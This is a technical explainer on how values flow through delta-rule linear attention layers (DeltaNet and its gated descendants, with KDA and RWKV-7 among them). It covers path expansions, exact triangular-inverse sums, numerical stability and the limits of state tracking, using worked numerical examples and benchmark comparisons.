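Every hop multiplies a path's weight by a write strength and a key overlap. If the overlaps are small, paths with many hops are individually negligible, but there are also many more of them. We can work out which effect wins for random keys. Suppose that the later keys point in independent, uniformly random directions in d dimensions, that every later token has write strength β, and that the query equals the source key. Each transition then multiplies the expected weight by 1 − β/d. After n later tokens, the expected total, leaving out the source's own write strength, is (1 − β/d)^n,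 and the paths with m hops contribute

C(n, m) (−β/d)^m

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the n tokens. The table shows this for ten later tokens with β = 1, next to the case where all the keys are identical.

| Hops | Number of paths | Random keys, 128 dimensions | Random keys, 16 dimensions | Identical keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.078 | −0.625 | −10 |
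| 2 | 45 | 0.003 | 0.176 | 45 |
| 3 | 120 | −0.0001 | −0.029 | −120 |
| 4 to 10 | 848 | below 0.0001 | 0.003 | 84 |
| All | 1,024 | 0.925 | 0.524 | 0 |

In 128 dimensions, the direct path and the ten one-hop paths sum to 0.922, compared with 0.925 for all paths, so an analyst could ignore the other 1,013. In 16 dimensions, the same eleven paths sum to 0.375 instead of 0.524, so the two-hop paths are needed as well. Reducing the write strength β helps as much as increasing the dimension d by the same factor, because the formula contains only the ratio β/d. For example, 16 dimensions with β = 0.1 give the same value as 160 dimensions with β = 1.

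The keys of trained models are probably closer to the 16-dimensional case. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) reports that the participation ratio of the keys, averaged over heads and layers, ranged from 11.6 to 16.1 in six trained models from the delta-rule family. This ratio estimates how many directions the keys effectively vary in, and it equals p if their variance is spread evenly over p directions. If the keys averaged to zero, a ratio of 16 would mean a mean squared overlap of 1/16, or a typical overlap of about 0.25, compared with 0.09 for random directions in 128 dimensions. This estimate is rough, since the keys in a text are not independent draws and an average can hide large differences between heads.

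Sequence length matters as much as key overlap. The short list of paths is adequate only while nβ/d is well below 1. With β = 1, random keys in 128 dimensions and a thousand later tokens, the expected contribution is about −345 from the seven-hop paths and about +335 from the eight-hop paths, but the expected total over all paths is 0.0004, so cutting off the sum at seven or eight hops would give a meaningless answer.

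A transition with β between 0 and 2 never lengthens a vector, so with unit-length keys and queries, the total weight of token i over all paths is at most β_i in magnitude. The contributions of large groups of paths must therefore cancel. This also helps limit recall error. According to *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026), the total error that later writes cause at β = 1 need not grow in proportion to their number, because later tokens also erase some of the disturbance that earlier ones caused.

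Cancellation on this scale also causes numerical problems. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (Sobczyk, Gottardo and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms for computing the matrix that sums the paths. The entries of this matrix always lie between −1 and 1, yet the paper describes an algorithm that relies on repeated matrix powers as "abysmally unstable". In one test, an unstable method reduced the accuracy of the language model Qwen3.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, from 76.1% to 0.2%.

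Identical keys are the extreme case. At β = 1, each of the 1,024 paths in the last column of the table has weight 1 or −1, and they cancel exactly because the first token after the source erases its value completely. At β = 0.5, the weights sum to 0.5^10, about 0.001, while their absolute values sum to 1.5^10, about 58.

However, this case is also the easiest to simplify. *DeltaProduct* (2025) includes a lemma that a product of generalized Householder matrices with the same key is again a generalized Householder matrix with that key. For n equal write strengths β, the combined strength is 1 − (1 − β)^n. An analyst can therefore replace a run of ten identical keys with one token before expanding the product, which leaves two paths instead of 1,024. The run may also contain tokens with orthogonal keys, because their matrices commute with the others and can be moved outside the run. A single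 partly overlapping key in the middle of the run prevents the merger.

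## DeltaNet: the exact sum over all paths

How much of an earlier value reaches an output depends only on the total over all paths. Many paths end in the same way, so we can add them up in groups instead of listing each one. Yang and colleagues use this grouping to train DeltaNet quickly, and it also gives the exact weight of every token.

### What each token actually writes

At each step of the delta update, token t adds a single outer product, u_t k_tᵀ, to the memory, where

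u_t = β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t)

Yang and colleagues call u_t a "pseudo" value. It is a corrected value: the token's own value minus whatever the memory already returns for its key, scaled by the write strength. The memory is the sum of these additions, S_t = Σ_{i≤t} u_i k_iᵀ, so DeltaNet is linear attention with corrected values in place of the original ones. If we substitute this sum for S_{t−1}, the memory drops out of the formula:

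u_t = β_t (v_t − Σ_{i<t} u_i (k_iᵀk_t))

In the three-token example from the previous section, all write strengths are 1 and the key overlaps are 0.6 (first and second), 0 (first and third) and 0.8 (second and third). The corrected values are

u_1 = v_1

u_2 = v_2 − 0.6 v_1

u_3 = v_3 − 0.8 u_2 = v_3 − 0.8 v_2 + 0.48 v_1

The query's dot products with the three keys are 0.8, 0.96 and 0.6, so the output is 0.8 u_1 + 0.96 u_2 + 0.6 u_3. Writing each u in terms of the v's gives 0.512 v_1 + 0.48 v_2 + 0.6 v_3, the same result as adding up the seven paths.

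The query reads each path from its last key, and u_i collects all the paths whose last key is k_i. This sorts the 2^t − 1 paths into t groups. We compute each group from the earlier ones, without listing its paths.

### Solving for all tokens at once

Let the rows of V be the values of n tokens, and define U, K and Q in the same way for the corrected values, keys and queries. Each token's overlaps with the earlier tokens, multiplied by its write strength, form the matrix

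L = tril(diag(β)KKᵀ, −1)

where diag(β) has the write strengths on its diagonal and tril(·, −1) keeps only the entries below the diagonal. The formula for the corrected values then becomes U = diag(β)V − LU, and solving for U gives

U = TV, with T = (I + L)⁻¹ diag(β)

The outputs are (QKᵀ ⊙ M)U, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and the mask M has ones on and below the diagonal, so that no query reads a later token. The token weight matrix is therefore

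P = (QKᵀ ⊙ M)T

Row t of P lists the weight of every value in output t. In the example, the matrices L and T are:

| | L | T |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Row 2 | (0.6, 0, 0) | (−0.6, 1, 0) |
| Row 3 | (0, 0.8, 0) | (0.48, −0.8, 1) |

Each row of T holds the coefficients of one of the three corrected values. Multiplying the query's overlaps (0.8, 0.96, 0.6) by T gives (0.512, 0.48, 0.6), which is row 3 of P.

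This calculation relies on two techniques from numerical linear algebra. The first is the WY representation, which Christian Bischof and Charles Van Loan introduced in 1985 for products of Householder matrices. Multiplying out n transitions gives 2^n terms, but every term except I ends in one of the n keys. If we group the terms by that last key, we get

A_1A_2 ⋯ A_n = I − Σ_i w_i k_iᵀ

where w_i is the sum of everything that stands in front of k_iᵀ. The vectors w_i follow the same rule as the corrected values, with each token's key in place of its value. In the example, w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 0.8) and w_3 = (0, 0.36).

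Computing u_t and w_t by their rule takes n sequential steps, because each vector depends on all the earlier ones. The second technique, the UT transform, replaces these steps with one triangular system, whose solution is U = TV and W = TK. Graphics processors can do most of this work as matrix multiplication, which they are very fast at.

In training, Yang and colleagues apply this only within chunks of typically 64 or 128 tokens and pass the memory from one chunk to the next. If S_0 is the memory at the start of a chunk, the corrected value of token i is u_i − S_0w_i, where u_i is the value computed as if nothing came before the chunk. To study a short stretch of a long text, an analyst can use the same split, treating S_0 as one additional source and expanding only the tokens after it.

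### Cutting off the sum by number of hops

All nonzero entries of L lie below the diagonal, so its n-th power is zero and the inverse is a finite series (a Neumann series):

(I + L)⁻¹ = I − L + L² − … + (−L)^{n−1}

The entry of L^m for tokens i and s sums the products of overlaps and write strengths over all chains of m hops from i to s. The m-th term therefore collects exactly the m-hop paths. *DeltaNet Explained (Part II)* describes the inverse in the same way, as a sum over all paths in a graph whose nodes are the tokens. In the three-token example, the series has three terms:

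| Hops | Weight of v_1 | Weight of v_2 | Weight of v_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −0.576 | −0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.512 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

We can truncate the series by keeping only paths of up to N hops, for any N. Each hop moves forward by at least one token, so the dropped paths all start more than N tokens back. The weights of the latest N + 1 tokens are therefore exact, and all of the error is in the weights of older tokens.

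*When Good Enough Is Optimal* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies the inverse in trained models, with the aim of speeding up the inversion on phone chips. These models use Gated DeltaNet, whose forgetting also shrinks the entries of L. In most of the recurrent layers of Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, the paper found more than 98% of the inverse's power within about 10 to 20 diagonals of the main one. Reaching 99% typically took 30 to 50 diagonals. The main diagonal, whose entries are all 1, presumably accounts for much of this power. The result suggests that most corrections involve nearby tokens, but it doesn't show how many hops they take, since a value can cross 20 tokens in anywhere from 1 to 20 hops.

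Stopping at three hops worked well on average but failed badly in some cases. In half precision, on chunks of 64 tokens, the truncated series had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 42 decibels, so the error had about 1/16,000 the power of the correct result. In the worst case, the ratio was −51 decibels, and the error had about 130,000 times the power of the correct result. Rounding and overflow explain part of this, because even the full series fell to −18 decibels in half precision.

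The main cause is the number of paths. A 64-token chunk has 1,891 three-hop chains and 37,820 four-hop chains between its first and last tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest entry grew from 978 to 16,216 when they raised the cutoff from three hops to four. The largest entries would be roughly this size if every pair of tokens in the chunk had an overlap of 0.8 at write strength 1. In that case, the exact entry for the first and last tokens would be −0.8 × 0.2^62, which is practically zero.

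Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the norm ‖L‖ is below 1, the error after N hops is at most ‖L‖^(N+1)/(1 − ‖L‖). In an artificial 64-token matrix with norm 0.55, three hops captured about 95.5% of the inverse and eight hops about 99.8%. But the bound does not apply to some real chunks. If the norm were below 1, no entry of a series cut off at three hops could exceed 4, yet one entry was 978.

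One method keeps the three-hop result only for tokens up to three positions apart, where it is exact, and recovers the rest through repeated corrections. With this method, Qwen3.5-4B had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) of 8.89, the same as with the standard algorithm. An analyst who wants a short list of paths should likewise compare the total weight of those paths with the exact weight.

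Solving for the inverse directly is much less prone to numerical error than summing the series. Sobczyk and colleagues prove that for write strengths up to 1, the condition number of I + L, which measures how much inversion can amplify errors, is at most n² for n tokens. For random triangular matrices with ones on the diagonal, the condition number almost surely grows exponentially in n. In single-precision tests on random keys with nonnegative entries, solving the system column by column was accurate almost to the last digit. Summing the series through repeated squaring was acceptable for 16 tokens, barely acceptable for 32 and completely wrong for 64 and 128.

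### The cost of the full matrix

Yang and colleagues do not use the full matrix P in training, because inverting I + L for a whole sequence takes time proportional to the cube of its length.

To analyse a trained model, we can compute P more cheaply by working backwards from the query. Start with g = q_t. For each token i, from t down to 1, calculate its weight and then update g:

P_{t,i} = β_i k_iᵀg, then replace g with g − P_{t,i}k_i

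The update multiplies g by the transition A_i, so each token's weight is computed from the query after the later transitions have been applied to it. In the example, g starts as (0.8, 0.6), which gives the third token a weight of 0.6. Then g becomes (0.8, 0), which gives the second token a weight of 0.48. Finally, g becomes (0.512, −0.384), which gives the first token a weight of 0.512.

Computing one output takes about n × d operations, where d is the number of entries in a key, and computing the whole matrix P takes about n² × d. For 4,096 tokens and 128 entries, that is about 2 billion operations, compared with 69 billion for n³, ignoring constant factors. Computing an ordinary attention matrix also scales as n² × d, so computing P should be practical for texts of moderate length.

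Zhang and colleagues measured the inverse in trained models so that they could approximate it. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* analyses KᵀK in one layer of a pretrained DeltaNet with 340 million parameters. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the overlap matrix KKᵀ, but it does not show which tokens overlap. Its main directions are fairly well aligned with the coordinate axes. The recurrence itself has no preferred axis, so the alignment probably comes from the layer's key computation, which applies SiLU to each coordinate separately. *DeltaTrace* (2026) gives attribution rules for Gated DeltaNet, the kind of method needed to follow the effects of changed keys.

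### Values still flow as in attention

Once we have P, we can ignore the hops inside a layer when we trace where values go. If x_i is the residual stream at position i and v_i = W_V x_i, a DeltaNet head with fixed token weights adds

Σ_i P_{t,i} W_OV x_i

to the stream at position t. This is the formula for an attention head, with a number for each pair of tokens and one OV matrix for all of them. It holds because the transitions multiply the memory from the right, where the keys are. They can shrink a stored value or reverse its sign, but they cannot turn it in any other direction. If they multiplied from the left, each value would go through its own product of matrices and a single OV matrix would no longer be enough, as in Ghodsi's rotating system.

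Layers therefore combine as they do in a transformer. A path through head F in the first layer and head G in the second has the token weights P^G P^F and the OV matrix W_OV^G W_OV^F. Two layers of twelve heads each again have 169 terms, no matter how many hops occur inside the heads. Feed-forward layers between them are nonlinear and still need separate treatment.

Real models complicate this in three ways:

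- Like GLA, DeltaNet normalizes each head's output. Once we freeze the normalization factor, we can absorb it into P.
- In most of the models that Yang and colleagues trained, a short convolution of width 4 follows the value projection. Each value then draws on four tokens with a different matrix for each, so one head can behave like four attention heads with different OV matrices. If an activation function follows the convolution, we have to freeze that as well.
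- Many gated descendants of DeltaNet have an output gate, which rescales each value channel at each position. With the gate frozen, the paths still add up exactly, but the OV matrix becomes W_O diag(z_t) W_V, where z_t is the gate at position t. It is then different for every output position.

We also can't read P as a set of shares. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, but the weights in the example sum to 1.592. Weights in P can also be negative. If we query the memory with (0, 1) after the second token, the output is 0.8 v_2 − 0.48 v_1. On a path through two layers, two negative weights multiply to a positive one, so the second layer can turn a subtraction back into a positive contribution.

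### Explaining the weights

The matrix P shows how much of each value arrives but not why, and its weights are harder to explain than attention weights. To illustrate this, we change only the third key in the example, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The table compares DeltaNet with linear attention and with softmax attention that uses the same overlaps as scores.

| Layer | Weights with the old third key | Weights with the new third key | Factor for token 1 | Factor for token 2 |
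|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 0.8, 0.96, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.96, 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax attention | 0.334, 0.392, 0.274 | 0.315, 0.370, 0.315 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| DeltaNet | 0.512, 0.48, 0.6 | −0.288, 0.48, 0.8 | −0.56 | 1 |

Softmax weights also depend on every token, because the normalizer sums over all of them. In the table, the first two softmax weights fall even though their keys and the query are unchanged.

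But the softmax normalizer rescales the weights of all the other tokens by the same factor. The ratio between the first two weights is still 0.85, because it depends only on their own scores. We can therefore analyse the scores before normalization, each of which involves just two tokens. Elhage and colleagues apply their second path expansion to these scores. In DeltaNet, the new third key reverses the sign of the first token's weight and leaves the second token's weight unchanged, so dividing by a common factor cannot undo the change.

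GLA falls between the two. Changing one token's decays can also affect earlier tokens differently, because their keys are spread differently over the channels, but within a channel the factor is the same for every earlier token. DeltaNet has no fixed set of channels in which this is true.

The second path expansion also grows much faster. If the first layer has twelve heads and we freeze the activation function and normalization between the layers, each second-layer key or query is a sum over 13 routes through the first layer. An overlap between two such vectors has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. An attention score is one overlap, but a two-hop path is a product of three overlaps, so it has 169³, or about 4.8 million, terms. Most of these overlaps are between two keys, so we would also have to explain why the model gives two tokens similar keys, not only why a query matches a key.

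We can at least measure the effect of a single intermediate token exactly. The total weight of all paths from token i to output t that stop at token j is

T_{j,i} P_{t,j} / β_j

Here T_{j,i} is the amount of v_i in token j's corrected value, and P_{t,j}/β_j is the weight of that corrected value in the output. In the original example, the paths of v_1 through the second token sum to −0.6 × 0.48 = −0.288. Setting the second token's write strength to zero removes these paths, so the weight of v_1 rises from 0.512 to 0.8. The paths through the third token sum to 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.288, so setting that token's write strength to zero instead lowers the weight from 0.512 to 0.224.

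Removing both tokens raises the weight from 0.512 to 0.8, even though the two single-token effects cancel. Adding those effects counts the two-hop path twice, because it stops at both tokens. The effects of single tokens therefore aren't additive, unlike the logarithms of GLA's decays.

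## Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and RWKV-7: how gates change the paths

DeltaNet erases old content only along the keys of new tokens, so it can't clear a full memory quickly. Its descendants in current language models add gates, numbers computed from each token that control how much the layer forgets, erases or writes. Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet in 36 of its 48 layers, and Qwen3.5-0.8B uses it in 18 of its 24 (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *REWY*). Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has spread beyond the Kimi models to models from Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026, *Complex KDA*).

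### One recurrence for the family

The ReWY paper writes DeltaNet and three gated descendants as a single recurrence. With the memory stored as a value-by-key matrix, each token takes three steps:

S⁻ = S_{t−1}D_t

r_t = w_t ⊙ v_t − S⁻e_t

S_t = S⁻ + r_t k_tᵀ

The layer first multiplies the memory by a diagonal matrix D_t, with one decay per key channel. It then reads the decayed memory with an erase vector e_t, subtracts the reading from the new value, and writes the difference under the key k_t. The write gate w_t has one number per value channel. An erase gate b_t scales each entry of the key to give e_t = b_t ⊙ k_t. Collecting the terms that contain the old memory gives the transition A_t = D_t(I − e_t k_tᵀ). DeltaNet is the case where D_t = I and every entry of both gates is β_t.

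| Layer | Transition | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | α(I − βkkᵀ) | βvkᵀ |
| KDA | D(I − βkkᵀ) | βvkᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | D(I − (b ⊙ k)kᵀ) | (w ⊙ v)kᵀ |
| RWKV-7 | D − κ(a ⊙ κ)ᵀ | vk̃ᵀ |

(The KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 papers store the transposed memory, so the factors appear there in the opposite order.)

*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RWKV-7, which does not quite fit the three steps. RWKV-7 reads the memory before the decay, with a removal key κ of unit length. It subtracts the reading under a ⊙ κ, where a is a vector of erase strengths, and writes the new value under a third vector, the replacement key k̃.

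### A scalar gate scales all paths equally

Gated DeltaNet comes from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*. Its decay α_t is a single number per head, and a number commutes with every matrix, so all the gates move to the front of the product:

A_{i+1} ⋯ A_t = (α_{i+1} ⋯ α_t)(I − β_{i+1}k_{i+1}k_{i+1}ᵀ) ⋯ (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

Every path from token i to output t therefore picks up the same factor, whichever tokens it stops at. Leaving out the source's own write strength, the two-hop path from the first of three tokens has the weight

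α_2α_3 · β_2β_3 (k_1ᵀk_2)(k_2ᵀk_3)(k_3ᵀq)

The token weight matrix is DeltaNet's matrix P multiplied entry by entry by the mask from Mamba-2, so the earlier results about DeltaNet's paths carry over with almost no extra work. For example, a run of identical keys still merges into one token. As in GLA, we can divide the gates' forgetting among the tokens, but we still can't divide the erasures.

### A per-channel gate changes every hop

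KDA gives each key channel its own decay. Siems and colleagues work out when such a decay commutes with the erase term: for every pair of channels c and c′,

β k[c] k[c′] (α[c] − α[c′]) = 0

must hold. Unless β is zero, the key can have nonzero entries only in channels that share the same decay. A typical key has nonzero entries almost everywhere, so the decays stay where they are in the product, between the erasures. The two-hop path becomes

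β_2β_3 (k_1ᵀD_2k_2)(k_2ᵀD_3k_3)(k_3ᵀq)

In general, a hop from token i to token j has the decay-weighted overlap

k_iᵀ D_{i+1} ⋯ D_j k_j = Σ_c k_i[c] · (α_{i+1}[c] ⋯ α_j[c]) · k_j[c]

This is the weight of a GLA path, with the later token's key in place of the query. The product includes the decays of tokens that the path skips. For example, if a path goes directly from the first token to the third, its weight still depends on the second token's decays.

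The three-token example from the DeltaNet sections shows the difference. All write strengths are 1, the keys are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and the query is (0.8, 0.6). The scalar gates are 0.5 at the second token and 0.8 at the third, and the corresponding KDA gates are (0.5, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.5).

| Path of the first value | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| k_1 → q | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
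| k_1 → k_2 → q | −0.576 | −0.230 | −0.187 |
| k_1 → k_3 → q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k_1 → k_2 → k_3 → q | 0.288 | 0.115 | 0.072 |
| Sum | 0.512 | 0.205 | 0.205 |

Every entry in the Gated DeltaNet column is 0.4 times the DeltaNet entry, while the factor in the KDA column varies by path. The Gated DeltaNet and KDA totals agree only because the first key lies entirely in channel 1, where both layers have the same decays, and the third token clears channel 2.

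Per-channel decays can also create hops between orthogonal keys. The keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have an overlap of zero, so in DeltaNet or Gated DeltaNet no path hops directly from one to the other. If decay multiplies the two channels by 0.5 and 0.9 between these keys, the overlap becomes 0.24 − 0.432 = −0.192. Measuring only the angles between keys would miss this hop. As in GLA, we can't rotate all keys and queries together without changing the output.

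### Erasing in one direction and writing in another

In KDA, the single number β controls both erasing and writing. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, separate the two, because erasing selects among key channels and writing selects among value channels. The two-hop path in their layer is

(k_1ᵀD_2e_2)(k_2ᵀD_3e_3)(k_3ᵀq)

so a path arrives at a token through its erase vector and leaves through its key. KDA's transition is already an asymmetric matrix whenever the decay doesn't commute with the erase term. However, its overlaps are symmetric: swapping the two keys, with the same decays in between, leaves the overlap unchanged. This is no longer true in Gated DeltaNet-2.

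For example, take the two orthogonal keys again, without decay. Let the erase gates be (0.5, 1) for the token with key (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0.5) for the token with key (0.8, −0.6). If the token with key (0.6, 0.8) comes first, the hop to the other token has an overlap of 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24. In the opposite order, the overlap is 0.24 − 0.48 = −0.24. In DeltaNet, reversing a hop can change its write strength but not the overlap between the keys.

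In DeltaNet and KDA, no transition lengthens a vector, which limits how large the sum over all paths can become. The separate erase vector in Gated DeltaNet-2 also removes this guarantee. For example, a transition with key (0.6, 0.8), erase gate (1, 0) and no decay can lengthen a vector by about 15%.

With the write gate, each value still reaches the output with one scalar weight, but the OV matrix becomes W_O diag(w_i) W_V, which depends on the source token i. If the layer also has an output gate, the OV matrix depends on the destination token too, so we can't reuse one matrix for all pairs of positions.

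In RWKV-7, the erase strengths apply when a path leaves a token instead of when it arrives:

(k̃_1ᵀκ_2)((a_2 ⊙ κ_2)ᵀκ_3)((a_3 ⊙ κ_3)ᵀq)

This path contains no decays, because RWKV-7 reads the memory before decaying it. In RWKV-7, each later token either decays a path or redirects it, whereas a KDA token does both when the path stops at that token. The removal and replacement keys come from the same vector, but RWKV-7 multiplies the removal key by learned numbers that range from about −5.3 to 9.4, according to Peng and colleagues. The two keys can therefore point in quite different directions.

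Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, go further and compute a separate unit vector e_t for erasing. Their transition is

D(I − γeeᵀ)(I − βkkᵀ)

where γ is the strength of the extra erasure. A path can now skip a token, stop at its erase vector, stop at its key, or stop at both in that order. Ten later tokens therefore give 4^10 paths, about a million, instead of 1,024. The paths that stop at both vectors of one token are usually small, because each contains the overlap eᵀk. Its average size was about 0.105 in a trained model, compared with about 0.07 for random directions in 128 dimensions.

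### The exact sum still works

For all of these layers, we can still add up the paths by solving a triangular system. For the ReWY family, the entry of L for a later token j and an earlier token i is k_iᵀD_{i+1} ⋯ D_j e_j, which is the weight of the hop between them. Hatamizadeh and colleagues remove the decays from the recurrence by dividing each key by the running product of decays and multiplying each erase vector by it. This gives a DeltaNet with two different vectors per token.

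RWKV-7 needs a second matrix for the first hop, because a path leaves its first stop through k̃ and every later stop through a ⊙ κ. Li and colleagues split each token into an erase step with a value of zero and an ordinary delta step, which doubles the number of rows in their system.

The backward calculation from the previous section needs only a small change. At each token i, the weight of the gated value w_i ⊙ v_i is k_iᵀg, and we then replace g with

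D_i(g − (k_iᵀg)e_i)

In the KDA example, this gives the first token a weight of 0.205, the same as adding up its four paths.

### Why designers added the gates

In their Gated DeltaNet paper, Yang and colleagues argue that DeltaNet cannot clear its memory quickly when the context changes, because each token edits only one key direction. Setting α close to zero clears everything at once. They tested models with 1.3 billion parameters on finding a short item hidden in a long text:

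| Task | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repetitive filler, 8K tokens | 98.8% | 30.4% | 91.8% |
| Number in ordinary prose, 4K tokens | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |

In the first task, the memory has to store almost nothing else, and the decay lowers Gated DeltaNet's score by a few points. In the second, the surrounding prose fills the memory, and DeltaNet has no fast way to clear it.

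KDA is designed to forget some features while keeping others. *Kimi Linear* reports that its hybrid model scored 51.0 with KDA and 47.9 with Gated DeltaNet on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning benchmark. On RULER, a long-context benchmark, it scored 84.3 with KDA and 80.5 with Gated DeltaNet at 128K tokens. Peng and colleagues gave RWKV-7 separate keys for a similar purpose, to control removal and replacement channel by channel.

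Later comparisons found smaller differences between scalar and per-channel decay. The table shows average benchmark scores from three 2026 papers. *FG²-GDN* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives each channel its own write strength but keeps the erase term symmetric so it can reuse KDA's training code.

| New layer and model size | Gated DeltaNet | KDA | New layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3 billion | 52.07 | 52.28 | 53.11 |
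| Gated DeltaNet-2, 31.6 billion | not tested | 61.25 | 62.67 |
| FG²-GDN, 1.3 billion | 52.79 | 53.19 | 53.95 |
| Erase-then-Delta, 25 billion | 48.16 | 48.31 | 49.38 |
| Erase-then-Delta, 25 billion, after long-context training | 57.37 | 58.31 | 58.45 |

The averages cover different benchmarks, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Each new layer beats KDA in its own paper, mostly by about one point. But Sun and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and a different random seed might change gaps of this size. Gains on retrieval are sometimes larger. With several competing keys in a text of 4K tokens, the smaller Gated DeltaNet-2 found the right item 37.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% for KDA. But Erase-then-Delta did worse than KDA when Li and colleagues tried to read older values back with their original keys.

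### Does decay shorten the paths?

A scalar gate does not change the mix of short and long paths between a given source and output, since all of them share one factor. But it reduces the weight of distant sources, which have the most many-hop paths. We can estimate the effect by adding a constant gate α to the earlier calculation with random keys in d dimensions. The gate multiplies the contribution of every path across n later tokens by α^n. If we add up the sizes of the expected m-hop contributions over all distances, each additional hop multiplies the sum by

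αβ / (d(1 − α))

With β = 1 and 16 dimensions, which is close to the effective number measured in trained delta-rule models, this factor is 0.06 for α = 0.5 and 0.56 for α = 0.9, so a few hops are enough. For α = 0.99 the factor is 6.2. The contributions then grow with each hop and cancel, so a short list of paths would be badly wrong. A per-channel gate can combine both cases in one head, because hops between distant tokens go only through the channels that decay slowly.

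Trained models seem to rely most on erasure when decay is weak. Li and colleagues compared the strengths of three ways their 128-dimensional heads remove content: decay, erasure under the write key, and erasure under a separate erase vector. When a head kept less than 30% of its memory per token on average, decay supplied most of the removal strength. When it kept at least 90%, the separate erase vector supplied 69.1%, about three times as much as erasure under the write key. These figures describe gate settings, not the amount of content removed, and the balance between decay and erasure may differ in a layer without a separate erase vector.

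Evidence also suggests that the hops matter for retrieval even in a layer with decay. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a version of Gated DeltaNet-2 that never subtracts what the memory returns, so each value has only its direct path. They kept the parameter count, memory size and per-channel decay unchanged, and moved the erase gate to the query.

| Test | With erase terms | Without |
|---|---|---|
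| Commonsense average | 53.1 | 52.6 |
| Number in prose, 4K tokens | 93.0 | 85.4 |
| Long identifier in prose, 2K tokens | 89.8 | 72.1 |
| Several competing keys, 4K tokens | 37.8 | 30.9 |

The second model could adapt to the missing terms during training, so the table doesn't show what would happen if we dropped the same paths from a model trained with them. It also doesn't separate one-hop paths from longer ones. An analyst who wants to ignore the erase terms in a trained layer has to test the effect of removing them from that layer, preferably on heads with weak decay.

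## Parity and permutations: what diagonal transitions cannot track

Transitions that mix key channels make a layer much harder to expand into paths, but they can also let it track systems in which the order of changes matters, which diagonal decays can't do. Mixing alone does not guarantee state tracking. A DeltaNet layer with write strengths of at most 1, for example, has the many paths that mixing creates but still can't track parity, such as whether a light switch is on or off after a series of flips.

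### A light switch and a row of balls

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes a simple and a hard case of state tracking. In the simple case, the input is a string of 0s and 1s. Each 1 flips a light switch and each 0 does nothing, so the final state depends on parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even). In the hard case, the input is a list of swaps among five balls, and the task is to say where a given ball ends up.

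Both are word problems, in which a model reads a sequence of group elements and computes their running product. The group for the switch has two elements, and the group for the balls is S_5, which contains all 120 permutations of five objects.

Counting the flips is enough to track the switch, but tracking the balls also requires knowing the order of the swaps. Suppose positions 1 to 3 hold balls a, b, c. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives b, c, a. The same two swaps in the opposite order give c, a, b.

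A delta-rule layer can handle both systems if β can reach 2. For the switch, the memory holds the number 1 under some key. Every flip uses that key with β = 2 and a value of zero, so it multiplies the stored number by −1. Every 0 has β = 0. For a swap of positions 1 and 2, the key is (1, −1, 0)/√2, and the transition depends on β as follows:

| β | Transition, row by row | Effect on a row (x, y, z) |
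|---|---|---|
| 1 | (½, ½, 0), (½, ½, 0), (0, 0, 1) | ((x + y)/2, (x + y)/2, z) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) | (y, x, z) |

The layer swaps the two entries at β = 2. At β = 1 it averages them, so no later transition can recover which item was where.

### Parity requires a sign change

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that this limitation is general. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it otherwise leaves unchanged. A finite-precision model with a fixed number of layers and a recurrence that is linear in the state can compute parity for inputs of any length only if, in at least one layer, some input produces a transition with an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. DeltaNet's transition has the eigenvalues 1 and 1 − β, and the second is negative only when β >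 1.

The proof considers an input that consists only of 1s, so the first layer applies the same update at every step. Take a state with a single number h that starts at 0:

- If the update is h → 0.5h + 1, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. After enough steps, rounding makes it constant.
- If the update is h → h + 1, the state counts the tokens until it runs out of digits.
- If the update is h → −h + 1, the state alternates between 1 and 0 forever, as parity does.

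Counting works for short inputs, but on long ones the rest of the network has to compute whether a large count is odd. Grazzi and colleagues note that this function is discontinuous and periodic, which makes it hard to learn.

The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies to it even though its transitions aren't diagonal. Gated DeltaNet only multiplies the transition by a positive number, which cannot make an eigenvalue negative. KDA's transition is a nonnegative diagonal matrix times a symmetric matrix. With β ≤ 1, neither factor has a negative eigenvalue, and the product of two such symmetric matrices has only nonnegative real eigenvalues. So none of these layers can compute parity at arbitrary length. They can't track swaps either, because tracking a single repeated swap amounts to computing parity.

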